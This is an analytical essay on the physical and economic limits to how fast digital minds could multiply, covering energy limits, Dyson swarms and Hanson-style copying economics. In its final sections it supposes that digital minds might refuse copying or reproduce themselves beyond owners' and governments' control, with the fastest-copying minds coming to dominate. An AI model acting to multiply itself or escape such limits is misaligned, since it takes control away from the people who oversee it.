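Suppose a computer resets a bit to 0 without keeping any record of what it was before. Two possible states have become one, and by the second law of thermodynamics the lost information has to reappear as disorder somewhere else, in the form of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least

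E = k_B × T × ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses the minimum energy needed to erase a bit to calculate a limit on chips' energy efficiency. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit answer erases at least eight bits, which the paper rounds up to ten to allow for the steps in between. A perfect chip could then do about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's best chips do about 10^13, which leaves room for 21 doublings in efficiency.

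Reliable chips would have to use much more energy than Landauer's minimum, because at that level random thermal motion would often flip bits. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum at about 100 times k_B × T per switch, which removes seven of the 21 doublings. Neural networks can tolerate some errors, so they might recover a few of those doublings.

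Existing chip technology has even less room to improve. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add up the energy that chips use to switch transistors, charge the wires between them and make up for leaking current. They estimate a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. Reaching that maximum would take seven or eight doublings, or about 21 years if the efficiency of graphics chips keeps doubling every 2.7 years.

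Progress in energy efficiency may already be slowing. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, notes that Nvidia's new Rubin chips are not clearly more efficient per operation than the previous generation, because they also draw about twice as much power. By Sharma's figures, Rubin chips can do 2.5 × 10^13 operations per joule with 4-bit numbers, so the limit of about 10^13 that *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives for present technology is probably too low. Ho and colleagues' maximum is still nearly 190 times higher than the Rubin figure.

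Some comparisons with Landauer's limit greatly overstate how much more efficient computing hardware can become. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calculates that AI hardware uses 5 × 10^19 times the minimum energy for each token of text, which would leave room for 65 doublings of efficiency. But that minimum is the energy needed to erase only about twelve bits, roughly the information in the token itself. Producing the token takes about a trillion operations, each of which also erases bits. For a single logic gate, the same paper puts energy use at 1,000 to a million times the minimum, which would leave room for 10 to 20 doublings.

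Thinking can take much less energy than it now does on chips, since the brain runs on 20 watts. If a digital mind needed only that much, instead of the kilowatt it needs at Carlsmith's central estimate, the population could double between five and six more times. At the maximum chip efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate, a mind that needed 10^15 operations per second would use about a fifth of a watt, not counting cooling, provided it could run on 4-bit arithmetic.

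In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman considers what Earth could support if computers were as efficient as brains. Collecting 5 or 10 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the planet would provide about a million watts per person, enough for 50,000 brain-equivalents each. The total would be 400 trillion minds running on about 8,000 terawatts. Generating that much power with nuclear reactors instead would cause more than 4 °C of warming, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula. The interview's introduction describes waste heat as the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around.

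Sharma's estimate is much lower because it uses present-day chips and assumes that a brain does 10^16 operations per second. Each mind would then need 10 kilowatts, so all the energy the world now uses could run two billion of them.

Reversible computing could in principle get below Landauer's limit, because a computer that never erases information doesn't have to release the heat that erasing produces. Nobody knows whether a useful machine could work this way. Ho and colleagues leave it out because it would require chips with a very different design.

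### How much room is left in total

Davidson and colleagues combine these limits with estimates for software and chip production. They measure progress in effective compute, the amount of computing hardware multiplied by how well the software uses it. They call the work a rough research note and leave out political and other human obstacles.

| Source of growth | Possible increase | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
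| Better software | 10^13 | 43 |
| More efficient chips, up to Landauer's limit | 10^6 | 20 |
| More chips, powered from Earth | 10^5 | 17 |
| More chips, powered by all the Sun's output | a further 10^9 | 30 |

The four rows can't be added up to find how many times the digital population could double, because the software estimate is mainly about the computation needed to train an AI, not to run one. If the computation needed to run a mind fell by the same factor, a mind that now needed 10^15 operations per second would need only 100, far below any plausible minimum.

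Without improvements in software, the population could double about 37 times on Earth and 66 times in the whole solar system. At one doubling a year, that would take 37 and 66 years. The Earth figure is probably a few doublings too high, because it assumes that the energy supply grows 3,000-fold, to about 60,000 terawatts. Today's best solar panels could not supply that much even if they covered the entire planet, and waste heat would also be a serious problem.

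### Collectors around the Sun

Most of the Sun's light misses Earth. Computers in space could use that light without heating Earth, though they would need large radiators to get rid of their own heat. Digital minds could move there more easily than humans, since they don't need air, food or gravity.

To capture nearly all the Sun's output, digital minds could build a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate how fast automated machines could build one by taking Mercury apart. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They use the power to launch material into space and turn it into collectors, which send back power to launch more. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured energy is usable, a tenth of this goes into launching material, half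 the material is suitable for collectors, and launched material takes five years to become working collectors. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four.

The 31 years follow from the same method that gave payback times for solar panels on Earth. Launching a kilogram takes 9 megajoules, so if only a tenth of the energy goes into launches, each kilogram requires 90 megajoules in total. In orbit, it supports enough collecting area to supply about 390 watts, which adds up to 90 megajoules in under three days. Without delays, the swarm could grow at a rate of about 136 a year. With the five-year delay, the formula for construction lags, r = a × e^(−rL), gives 0.98 a year, a doubling every eight and a half months. The delay therefore matters far more than the efficiency of the collectors or the launchers. With a ten-year delay, the swarm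 would double about every 15 months.

Heat may be a more serious problem. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, points out that the machines would beam so much power to such a small planet that its surface would overheat after about two decades. If half the energy turned into heat and the equipment could work at up to 2,000 kelvin, dismantling Mercury would take about 850 years. With equipment that worked at 4,000 kelvin, roughly the highest melting point of any known material, it would take about 50 years.

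But the swarm may not need all of Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg allow for collectors as heavy as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, though they expect the reflecting film to be about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. If 1 per cent of the planet were enough, the 850 years would fall to about 14. The blogger also suggests mining asteroids, where launches would take less energy because gravity is weak, and which could shed heat more easily. The 31-year figure is therefore doubtful for Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, but a swarm could still in principle be built within decades.

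### The speed of light

After a population is using all the Sun's output, it can get more energy only by travelling to other stars. Nothing can travel faster than light, so after t years of expansion it can have reached at most the stars within t light-years. If stars are spread evenly, their number is proportional to the volume of that sphere, which is proportional to t³. Once the population uses all the energy within reach, its growth rate can't exceed

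r = 3/t

because the growth rate of t³ is 3/t. The limit falls below the Hutterites' 4.2 per cent after 71 years and below 1 per cent after 300. After 375 years, it is below the 0.8 per cent at which the human population is growing today.

Nachtrieb and Smith use the same reasoning to find how far a population can expand before a given growth rate becomes impossible. The distance in light-years is 3 divided by the growth rate r. A population that doubles every year could keep up that rate for only 4.3 light-years, barely beyond the nearest star.

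Spreading to other galaxies would not sustain exponential growth for long. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light could reach about four billion galaxies before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of reach. If each galaxy had as many stars as the Milky Way, all like the Sun, using their entire output would allow about 70 doublings beyond the Sun's whole output, or about 114 from today's energy use. Even if travel were instant, the human population at its present growth rate would need all of that output in about 10,000 years.

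Neither a population of digital minds nor the human population can grow exponentially forever. The claim that human growth could not match digital growth is therefore true only for a limited period, or if it is about how large the two populations become.

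## What economic theory predicts when workers can be copied

Physical limits would allow dozens of doublings, but digital minds would multiply only as long as someone kept paying for the hardware to run them. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that people would keep adding digital workers until each earned no more than its hardware cost. The workforce could then grow as fast as factories could build computers, and the economy might double in months or even weeks. Many economists doubt this, often because output also depends on tasks that are hard to speed up.

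### Why copying drives wages down to hardware costs

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an emulated contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her. The copy would start with no possessions and might have to borrow money to buy its own hardware. If it could repay the loan and still earn enough to find life worth living, she might well agree. Hanson points out that just a few such lawyers would keep making copies until wages in the profession fell to about the lowest that any of them would accept. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

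The owner of an AI system may not need its consent, so hardware costs would set the stopping point. Suppose a digital worker earns $60,000 a year at first, and its hardware and electricity cost $6,000 a year. Suppose also that labour and capital each earn half of all income, which gives a wage of

w = $60,000 × (K/L)^½

where K is the amount of capital (machines and buildings) and L is the number of workers, both set to 1 at the start. The table shows what happens as owners add workers while K stays the same.

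| Workers (L) | Wage | Profit on one more copy | Total output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $60,000 | $54,000 | 1 |
| 4 | $30,000 | $24,000 | 2 |
| 25 | $12,000 | $6,000 | 5 |
| 100 | $6,000 | $0 | 10 |

Copying stops when there are 100 times as many workers. If the amount of capital then doubles, the wage rises to about $8,500 and copying is profitable again until the number of workers, and therefore output, has doubled too. With a fixed human workforce, doubling the capital would raise output by only 41 per cent, and each further machine would add less than the one before. Copying removes these diminishing returns because it can supply workers for every new machine.

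Cheaper hardware increases the number of workers more than it increases output. If the yearly cost per worker fell from $6,000 to $3,000, copying would continue until there were 400 workers instead of 100, but output would only double.

A company that controlled all the copies would stop adding workers earlier, because each extra worker lowers the wage of all the others. In the example, it would make the most money with 25 workers. Hanson expects some families of copies to limit their numbers for this reason, especially if they have training costs to recover. The population would then be a quarter as large, but it could still grow at the same rate as capital.

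Emulations might also refuse to work for so little. Hanson doubts this would keep wages up for long, because lenders would seek out the people most willing to accept low pay, and those people would have the most copies.

### How fast Hanson's model economy grows

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, builds this idea into a standard model of economic growth. Total output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

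where A is the general level of technology, L is all labour, human and digital, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Hanson sets α to 0.25, β to 0.5 and γ to 0.02. The human population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, technology improves by 1 per cent a year, and the price of computers halves every two years.

While humans do all the work that requires intelligence, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year and doubles every 16 years. Once digital workers are cheap enough to replace them, growth rises to 45 per cent a year and the doubling time falls to 18 months. If people still want some services from other humans, and those services keep a 5 per cent share of output, the doubling time is 27 months.

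The number of digital minds grows faster than the economy because their wage falls while their share of total income stays the same. The economy grows at 0.45 a year and the wage falls at 0.35 a year, as fast as the price of computers, so the number of digital minds grows at 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 a year and doubles about every ten months.

Most of this growth depends on computers getting cheaper. Hanson's exponents, which he chose to be conservative, add up to 0.77, so doubling workers, computers and other capital raises output by only 71 per cent. If the price of computers stopped falling, the same formula would give growth of only about 4 per cent a year, even with digital workers. The price assumption has held up well so far, since a dollar now buys about 49 per cent more AI computing each year.

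In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson argues that making workers as quickly as the economy needs them could alone easily double or quadruple the growth rate, shortening a 15-year doubling time to between four and eight years. He adds that cheaper computing would shorten it further, as would the faster innovation that comes when more people and machines use computers.

Binder's calculations for real industries give doubling times of around a year, even if computer prices don't fall. He assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the factories, workers and materials doubles output. The Foundation for American Innovation criticises forecasts of explosive growth for relying on models with constant returns to capital. That criticism applies to an economy with a fixed workforce. When machines can also make the workers, constant returns seem a reasonable assumption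 until land, ores or energy become scarce. After that, Hanson's smaller exponents may be more accurate.

Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate. The results are extremely sensitive to the share of income that goes to human labour. When that share falls from 25 to 24.1 per cent, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. At 24 per cent, steady growth becomes impossible and the economy accelerates without limit. Because the results change this much over one percentage point, the model can show that explosive growth is conceivable, but it gives little indication of how fast that growth would be.

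### The argument from earlier eras of growth

Hanson's other argument relies on history. He divides the past into eras in which the economy grew at a roughly constant rate, separated by sudden jumps to much faster rates. The table gives the figures from his 2008 article.

| Era | Doubling time | Doublings | Faster than the era before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 | unknown |
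| Farming | 900 years | 7 | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 so far | 60 times |

If another change of the same kind happened, the economy would grow 60 to 250 times faster. Hanson's article puts the new doubling time between a week and a month, but dividing the current doubling time of 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months.

The shorter times seem to come from an earlier paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which fits two formulas to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. The first, a sum of four exponential curves, suggests that the economy's next doubling time could be between two and a half weeks and four years. The second combines three curves so that one era can blend slowly into the next, and it gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Both fit about equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per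 cent. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message Hanson posted that June, gave a range of one month to four years.

The choice of formula can therefore change the forecast from four years to under two weeks. Hanson prefers the second formula, but its predictions have not held up well since. It puts the industrial era's underlying doubling time at 6.3 years, which the world was still approaching, and predicts that industry would overtake farming as the main source of growth in 2020. By then the economy should have been doubling about every twelve and a half years. But according to *Hyperbolic growth*, a list of doubling times since AD 1, world output took about 15 years to double up to 1975, 20 years up to 1995 and more than 20 years after that.

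The dates are even less reliable. If the industrial era contained as many doublings as the hunting or farming era, it would have ended in 1996 or 1976 under the second formula. Hanson gets 2072 by comparing the industrial era with the growth of animal brains before humans appeared, but brain size isn't economic output. When he tested the formula on data up to 1900, it put the industrial transition in about 2060 instead of 2020. He concludes that the method predicts growth rates better than dates.

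Even the growth rates rest on only two past transitions, to farming and to industry. Two cases are too few to show the likely range for the size of the next speed-up, or whether there will be one. The data are also poor, because estimates of prehistoric output are guesses based on prehistoric population, which is itself uncertain. In the debate over *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, one growth modeller concedes the data are so bad that advanced mathematics may be no more informative than informal argument.

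The same history may be one long acceleration with random interruptions, rather than a series of separate eras. David Roodman's model, published by Open Philanthropy, treats it this way, which is closer to Kremer's explanation of population growth. Hanson found that a simple hyperbolic curve, with an average error of 10 per cent, fits much worse than his eras, but Roodman's model allows for chance and is harder to rule out.

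History gives some reason not to dismiss very fast growth just because it is unprecedented. A farmer in 1500 who extrapolated from the previous five thousand years would have thought a 15-year doubling time absurd. But we can't infer from history alone that the next doubling time will be about a month. The case for a new era depends mostly on whether copying workers would have the effects that Hanson describes.

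### The Duplicator

In the cases discussed so far, the number of digital workers grows because capital grows or computers get cheaper. Karnofsky describes a feedback loop in which the workers' own ideas also raise output, which pays for more workers. He illustrates it with the Duplicator, an imaginary machine that makes instant copies of people.

In one of his examples, 100 people each produce one unit of resources a year, and making one duplicate takes ten units. Their ideas raise everyone's productivity by 5 per cent in the first year. The table continues the example, assuming that productivity growth is proportional to the number of people, and compares it with a population that has no new ideas.

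| Year | People, with new ideas | People, without new ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 221 | 195 |
| 12 | 447 | 285 |
| 15 | 1,085 | 380 |
| 19 | 49,000 | 556 |

The two populations are hard to tell apart for the first eight years. By year 19 the first grows more than fivefold a year, while the second still grows by 10 per cent.

The growing difficulty of finding good ideas would matter less with copying than it does now. If output is proportional to the stock of machines and digital workers, the growth rate is roughly

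r = s × A

where A is how much each unit of that stock produces in a year, after replacing what wears out, and s is the share that owners reinvest. A better production method then raises the growth rate itself, and not only the level of output. Harder ideas would make r rise more slowly, but it would go on rising as long as A did.

Growth in the Duplicator economy can't stay hyperbolic for long. A factory can't produce more than physics allows from its energy and materials, so A must eventually stop rising. The population would then grow at a constant rate until it ran short of resources. The loop is a good reason to expect the doubling time to shorten at first, but we can't work out from it how short the doubling time would get.

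### Bottleneck tasks

A bottleneck task is one that production requires and that doesn't speed up when other tasks do. For example, doubling the supply of scalpels doesn't let surgeons treat twice as many patients. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that such tasks could hold back growth even if machines became extremely good at everything else.

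How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At one or more, a large enough increase in one input can always make up for a lack of another. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a task that starts with 10 per cent of total income, output is

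Y = 1/(0.1/B + 0.9/Z)

where B is the amount of the bottleneck task and Z is the amount of everything else, both starting at 1. If Z rises to 10 while B stays at 1, output rises to 5.3. At Z = 100 it is 9.2. However large Z becomes, the second term can only shrink to zero, and output can never be more than 1/0.1, or ten times its starting level.

An economy that doubled every year would come close to that ceiling in a few years. The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity, as the table shows for the same 10 per cent task.

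| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible increase in output |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times |
| 0.9 | 1 billion times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Economists can estimate such elasticities from small changes in today's economy, but nobody has observed an economy in which the output of most tasks grows a thousandfold while one stays fixed. People might find ways to do without the bottleneck, which would raise the elasticity, or they might run out of ways to do so.

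A bottleneck would also limit copying, because it lowers what each new digital worker earns. Suppose that digital minds do everything except the bottleneck task and need only their own hardware. With an elasticity of 0.5, the wage in the earlier example would fall from $60,000 to $6,000 once there were about 23 times as many digital minds. Copying would then stop until hardware got cheaper. If hardware became 100 times cheaper, the population could grow by another factor of about 14, but output would rise by less than half.

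Humans could move into the bottleneck task as machines took over their other work. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. In the 10 per cent example, moving everyone into the bottleneck would raise B to 10 and the ceiling from 10 to 100 times, if everyone could do it equally well. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, lets users choose between this case and the opposite one, in which workers who lose their jobs to machines never find new ones.

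### Recent models of automation

In Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, computers can do any economically valuable task if they have enough computing power. The amount of a task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power assigned to the task and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo divides tasks into bottlenecks, which are essential if growth is to continue unhindered, and supplementary work, which isn't. He finds that the economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks, and that output then grows in proportion to computing power.

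People may always do some supplementary work because, according to Restrepo's argument as explained in Fortune (2026), much of what people do for a living isn't important enough to justify the computing power. The survival of human jobs therefore wouldn't be evidence that growth was about to slow. Human wages would settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. In Hanson's argument, copying also stops at that wage.

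Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one assumption. Computers often find physical skills that are easy for people, such as handling objects, much harder than mathematics or logic. If some essential physical task can never be automated, human labour keeps a fixed share of income, β, and the growth rate of output is

r = (1 − β) × (growth of computing power) + β × (growth of human labour and its productivity)

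If β were one half and computing power grew at 0.92 a year, output would still grow at more than 0.46 a year. It would not stop at the tenfold ceiling, even though the human task is five times as large, because Bara's formula has an elasticity of one.

Bara also gives an example in which physical work takes 10 million times as much computation as cognitive work, and machines need about 92 years to take it over. The example assumes that the world's AI chips can do 10^22 operations a year, but elsewhere Bara says they can do roughly that many in a second. It also includes only half a million workers. With today's 40 million H100-equivalents and 3.5 billion workers, and Bara's figure of 10^21 operations for an hour of physical work, computing power would have to grow about 5,600-fold for machines to take over physical work. That would take a little over nine years at the recent growth rate,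 or 43 years at Bara's slower rate of 0.2.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn each task from data that people and machines create by doing it. When tasks depend strongly on each other, all of them are eventually automated, but the last ones take a very long time to automate. Humans keep doing those tasks because machines are still too inefficient at them to be worth the computing power. Growth still explodes within a finite time if the economy can also accumulate capital.

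These papers predict different growth largely because they make different assumptions about automation. Restrepo, like Farboodi and colleagues, assumes that machines could do any task with enough computing power or data, and finds that bottlenecks delay fast growth without preventing it. Bara assumes that machines can never do one essential task, and finds that growth slows. The prediction therefore depends on whether any essential task is impossible to automate, which a growth model can't determine.

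The claim about digital minds assumes full automation, so no production task would require a human, but two kinds of bottleneck could remain. Some inputs, such as land, can't be manufactured, and *GATE* includes one such input for that reason. People may also insist on human carers, singers or priests, however good the machines are.

The second kind would slow the growth of measured output more than the growth of industry. As manufactured goods became cheaper, people would spend most of their money on human services. In the formula with a 10 per cent bottleneck, when everything else has grown 100-fold, 92 per cent of all income goes to the human task, and doubling everything else again raises output by only 4 per cent. But a chip factory doesn't need services such as singing, so Binder measures physical output instead of GDP. He thinks the speed of industrial growth doesn't depend on whether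 AI can replace doctors or babysitters.

Even if GDP grew slowly, the world could still afford a great many digital minds. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. If it rose tenfold and then stopped growing, a tenth of annual output would be about $100 trillion. At today's chip prices and Carlsmith's central estimate, that would be enough to equip about six billion new minds every year, if there were demand for them.

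### Who would buy it all

A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* wonders who would be "buying a car every other day" in an economy that doubled every month. The commenter argues that as long as humans remain in control, the economy can grow only as fast as humans want more things.

Demand for ordinary goods would last for a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If owners reinvested half of what an automated economy produced, output would double every 20 months and reach that level in about five and a half years. People would want other things after that, but perhaps not enough for demand to keep doubling every 20 months.

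Other commenters reply that factories don't need consumers to make more factories. They compare the automated economy to machines landed on an alien planet, which could keep building more of themselves regardless of what the local animals wanted. Rival countries might also put their output into an arms race, or a ruler might try to remake the world to suit an ideology. The first commenter objects that these are special cases and not what economists normally mean by growth.

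The physical capacity to produce doesn't depend on consumers, but somebody has to decide to use it. If digital minds earned and owned money, they could be the buyers, like the emulations in Hanson's 1994 essay, who spend their savings on copies. If they were only tools, their number would depend on what their human owners wanted.

Limited demand would affect the final size of the population more than its early growth rate. If every human wanted 100 digital minds, total demand would be 820 billion. The population would have to double more than 14 times to reach that number from the 40 million that today's chips could run. At one doubling a year, it could grow faster than the human population for 14 years before demand was met.

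### How much would owners reinvest?

The fastest growth rates assume that nobody consumes anything. In a standard model of saving, people choose the growth rate

g = (r − ρ)/θ

where r is the fastest rate the economy could manage. The number ρ measures how strongly people prefer to have things sooner, including any fear that a disaster will destroy what they save. The number θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and a higher θ makes them less willing to give up something now for much greater wealth later. Most estimates of θ are between 1 and 2. If ρ is 0.1 and θ is 1.5, an economy that could grow at 0.95 would grow at 0.57.

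In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder illustrates how plausible saving would lower the growth rate from between 0.59 and 0.95 a year to between 0.32 and 0.57. The economy would then double every 1.2 to 2.2 years instead of every 9 to 14 months. Even 0.32 is more than four times the ceiling for human population growth. An economy that could grow at 0.59 would slow to that ceiling if its owners reinvested only about an eighth of what was left after replacing worn-out capital.

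Binder expects competition to raise saving. If two countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have more than twice the other's production after two years. A country that feared its rival would find it hard to consume much. Uncertainty could lower saving, and *GATE* includes an option in which investors who doubt the returns from AI spend less on it.

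Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, distinguishes two kinds of growth by how much people save. In slow growth, which we have now, people's impatience limits investment and keeps returns fairly low. In fast growth, investment is so profitable that people invest nearly everything they have, and only the world's total wealth limits it. If Hanson is right, today's saving rates would be a poor guide to how much people would reinvest if their money could double in a year.

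### Sceptics

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* predicts vast numbers of emulations living near subsistence and an economy that doubles every month or so. The economist Bryan Caplan rejected this forecast on Econlib in 2016. He argued that political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks would keep the world economy from ever doubling in a year, let alone a month, and that Hanson had nothing like the extraordinary evidence such a claim needs.

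One reader replies that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity and space, and that emulations could do politics and business at a thousand times human speed. Another, signing as Eliezer Yudkowsky, asks which part of the economy no technology could ever double in a year. There is no such part on Caplan's short list. His demand for evidence is fair for monthly doublings, because forecasts of them depend on two historical transitions or on machines that nobody has built. It is less compelling for yearly doublings, because Binder's figures come from the measured inputs of real factories.

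Vinding gives more detailed reasons in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*. Most economists forecast slower growth, science seems to produce fewer breakthroughs for the same effort, and many machines are already close to their greatest possible efficiency. Electric motors, for example, turn about 90 per cent of their electricity into motion. Vinding also points to the slowing growth of supercomputers and to signs that the computing power used to train AI was no longer growing quickly after 2018.

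The last of these has turned out to be wrong, as the stock of AI chips has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. The point about efficiency is right but doesn't matter much here, because an economy that copies its workers can grow by building twice as many motors, even if the motors don't get better. The economists' forecasts mostly extend trends from economies that couldn't manufacture workers.

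Vinding's stronger argument is that AI researchers are only one part of a much larger system. Even a million times as many digital programmers would soon have to wait for chips and electricity, so whether intelligence can explode depends on whether the whole economy can. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who notes that Intel has long used its own chips to design better ones, yet its growth has slowed as it has got larger. But Intel still had to hire people, and it sold its chips to an economy growing by a few per cent a year. Its history is good evidence against explosive growth from better software alone, but much weaker evidence about an economy in which machines also build chip plants, power stations and more workers.

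## Whether owners, governments or digital minds would hold growth back

Even if industry could double the number of digital minds every year, the people in charge might choose not to. Owners could stop buying, governments could restrict growth by law, and digital minds could refuse to let anyone copy them. Such limits could keep the population far below what the hardware would support, but they are hard to maintain when a rival can gain by ignoring them.

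### Limits on chips, power and copying

The number of digital minds is the total computing power available (H) divided by the computing power each mind needs (h), so a government could restrict either the hardware or what people run on it. Chips are easier to restrict because chip plants are large and few. But under a limit on chips, better software could still reduce the computing power each mind needs. At the recent pace of software progress, the population could double about every seven months until those efficiency gains ran out. The same is true of a limit on electricity, and more efficient chips would also provide more computing power from the same amount of electricity.

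A limit on copying digital minds would leave in place the machines that could run them, and anyone who broke the rule could fill those machines with copies in minutes. If the chip stock grew 2.5-fold a year during a five-year ban, there would be room for about 100 times as many minds when the ban ended as when it began. Some of the experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed gave the sudden growth that could follow as a reason against a temporary ban.

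A government could also ban only the minds it thought were conscious. Forethought suggests minimum standards for the kinds of minds people may create, and argues that the rules shouldn't depend on agreement about which systems are conscious, because agreement is unlikely. Developers might respond to either kind of rule by building systems that did the same work without the forbidden features. Shiller thinks companies may make AI seem less like a person anyway, to win acceptance, and that law or taboo could discourage the more sociable kinds. The number of digital minds might then stay small while machine labour grew just as fast.

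A developer can restrict only its own models, and a state only what happens within its reach. Limiting the world's population of digital minds would require nearly all the states able to build chips to agree, or one of them to be strong enough to compel the rest. The minds themselves would have a say only if their owners or the law gave them one.

Owners could also hold growth back unintentionally, if they run out of uses for more digital minds. Shiller's median forecast based on demand rises from 4.8 million digital minds in 2030 to 253 million in 2035, 561 million in 2040 and 874 million in 2045. The growth rate falls from 0.79 a year in the first five years to 0.16 in the next five and 0.09 in the last five, which is only a little above the 7 per cent ceiling for human population growth. But Shiller doesn't try to model an economy that AI has transformed, so these figures are better evidence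 about the next twenty years than about full automation.

### What experts expected in 2025

Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, 7 professional forecasters, and 4 people with no specific expertise. They warn that the sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The median estimate of the chance of a conscious digital mind by 2040 was about 50 per cent among the digital minds researchers and 15 per cent among the forecasters, though the forecasters were a very small group.

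For the whole sample, the median chance was 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. The median chance that anyone would ever create one was 73 per cent.

Respondents then had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They estimated how long digital minds would take to match the total welfare capacity (how much a being can benefit or suffer) of various numbers of humans. Most doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much to the total in the first ten years, so the answers probably also give a rough idea of how many digital minds there would be. The doubling times in the table are calculated from the medians.

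| Humans matched | Median years after the first digital mind | Doubling time since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 weeks |
| 1 million | 2 | 5 weeks |
| 1 billion | 5 | 16 weeks |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 6 months |

The early doublings are the easiest to believe, because the hardware for them would already exist. A trillion minds at Carlsmith's central figure would need 25,000 times today's stock of AI chips. That stock has been doubling every nine months, which is slower than even the six-month doubling time in the last row, so the later doublings require either much better software or a chip industry that grows much faster.

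Some respondents expected far slower growth. The mean time to match a billion humans, excluding those who answered "never", was 89 years, compared with a median of five years.

Several possible constraints on growth depend on people's choices. Investors might not provide enough capital, at least at first. Governments might ban digital minds, limit how fast companies could make them, or require monitoring that became expensive as the population grew. Developers might keep the first digital minds inside the company while observing their behavior. People might also be unwilling, on ethical grounds, to create a population whose interests outweighed their own.

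In one scenario from the responses, people create a million digital minds within five years without thinking much about it. They might then realise what they had done and stop, in which case the population would take hundreds of years to reach a billion. Or the minds might want to reproduce, in which case their population could pass a billion within another couple of years.

### Rivals that grow faster

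A country that limits its growth soon falls far behind if other countries don't limit theirs. In Binder's example of two economies that start out equal, the one that reinvests everything produces about 2.2 times as much after two years as the one that reinvests half. If both continued this way, it would produce 7 times as much after five years and 55 times as much after ten.

A country that held its growth to an ordinary 3 per cent a year would fall behind even sooner. A rival that started at a hundredth of its size and grew at a rate of 0.8 a year would catch up in six years. An agreement among the largest powers would therefore have to include small countries before long.

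Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, expect that rivals may race to outgrow each other rather than attack immediately, because whichever gains overwhelming military dominance could then easily coerce the others. They think access to space could decide such a race, since nearly all of the solar system's resources lie beyond Earth and no stable arrangement divides them up.

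This is a better argument against limiting industry than against limiting digital minds. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres make up only 0.5 per cent of output, and many of the systems they run might be too simple to count as minds. A country could perhaps ban person-like AI and still keep pace with its rivals. It would fall behind only if the banned minds did the work better or more cheaply than the permitted systems.

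### Selection among copies

The minds that get copied most become the most common, whatever the rest prefer. Suppose only one emulation in a million is willing to be copied, and its copies are equally willing. If their number doubles every year while nobody copies the others, they will be the majority after twenty years. Hanson argued in 1994 that fast, cheap copying could make natural selection a powerful influence on human values again, and that most emulations would come to value life even when it was hard or short.

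Bostrom and Shulman worry that if employers wanted compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass, with every copy consenting. They also warn that without regulation, whatever reproduces best in the very short run would override the values of governments and voters.

By the same reasoning, people who want large families should come to dominate the human population, yet human fertility has fallen. That fall is weak reassurance about digital minds, because this selection is slow and unreliable in humans. A generation takes about thirty years, and children often reject their parents' views on family size. A copy of a digital mind starts with all of the original's views and can be ready to make its own copies within minutes.

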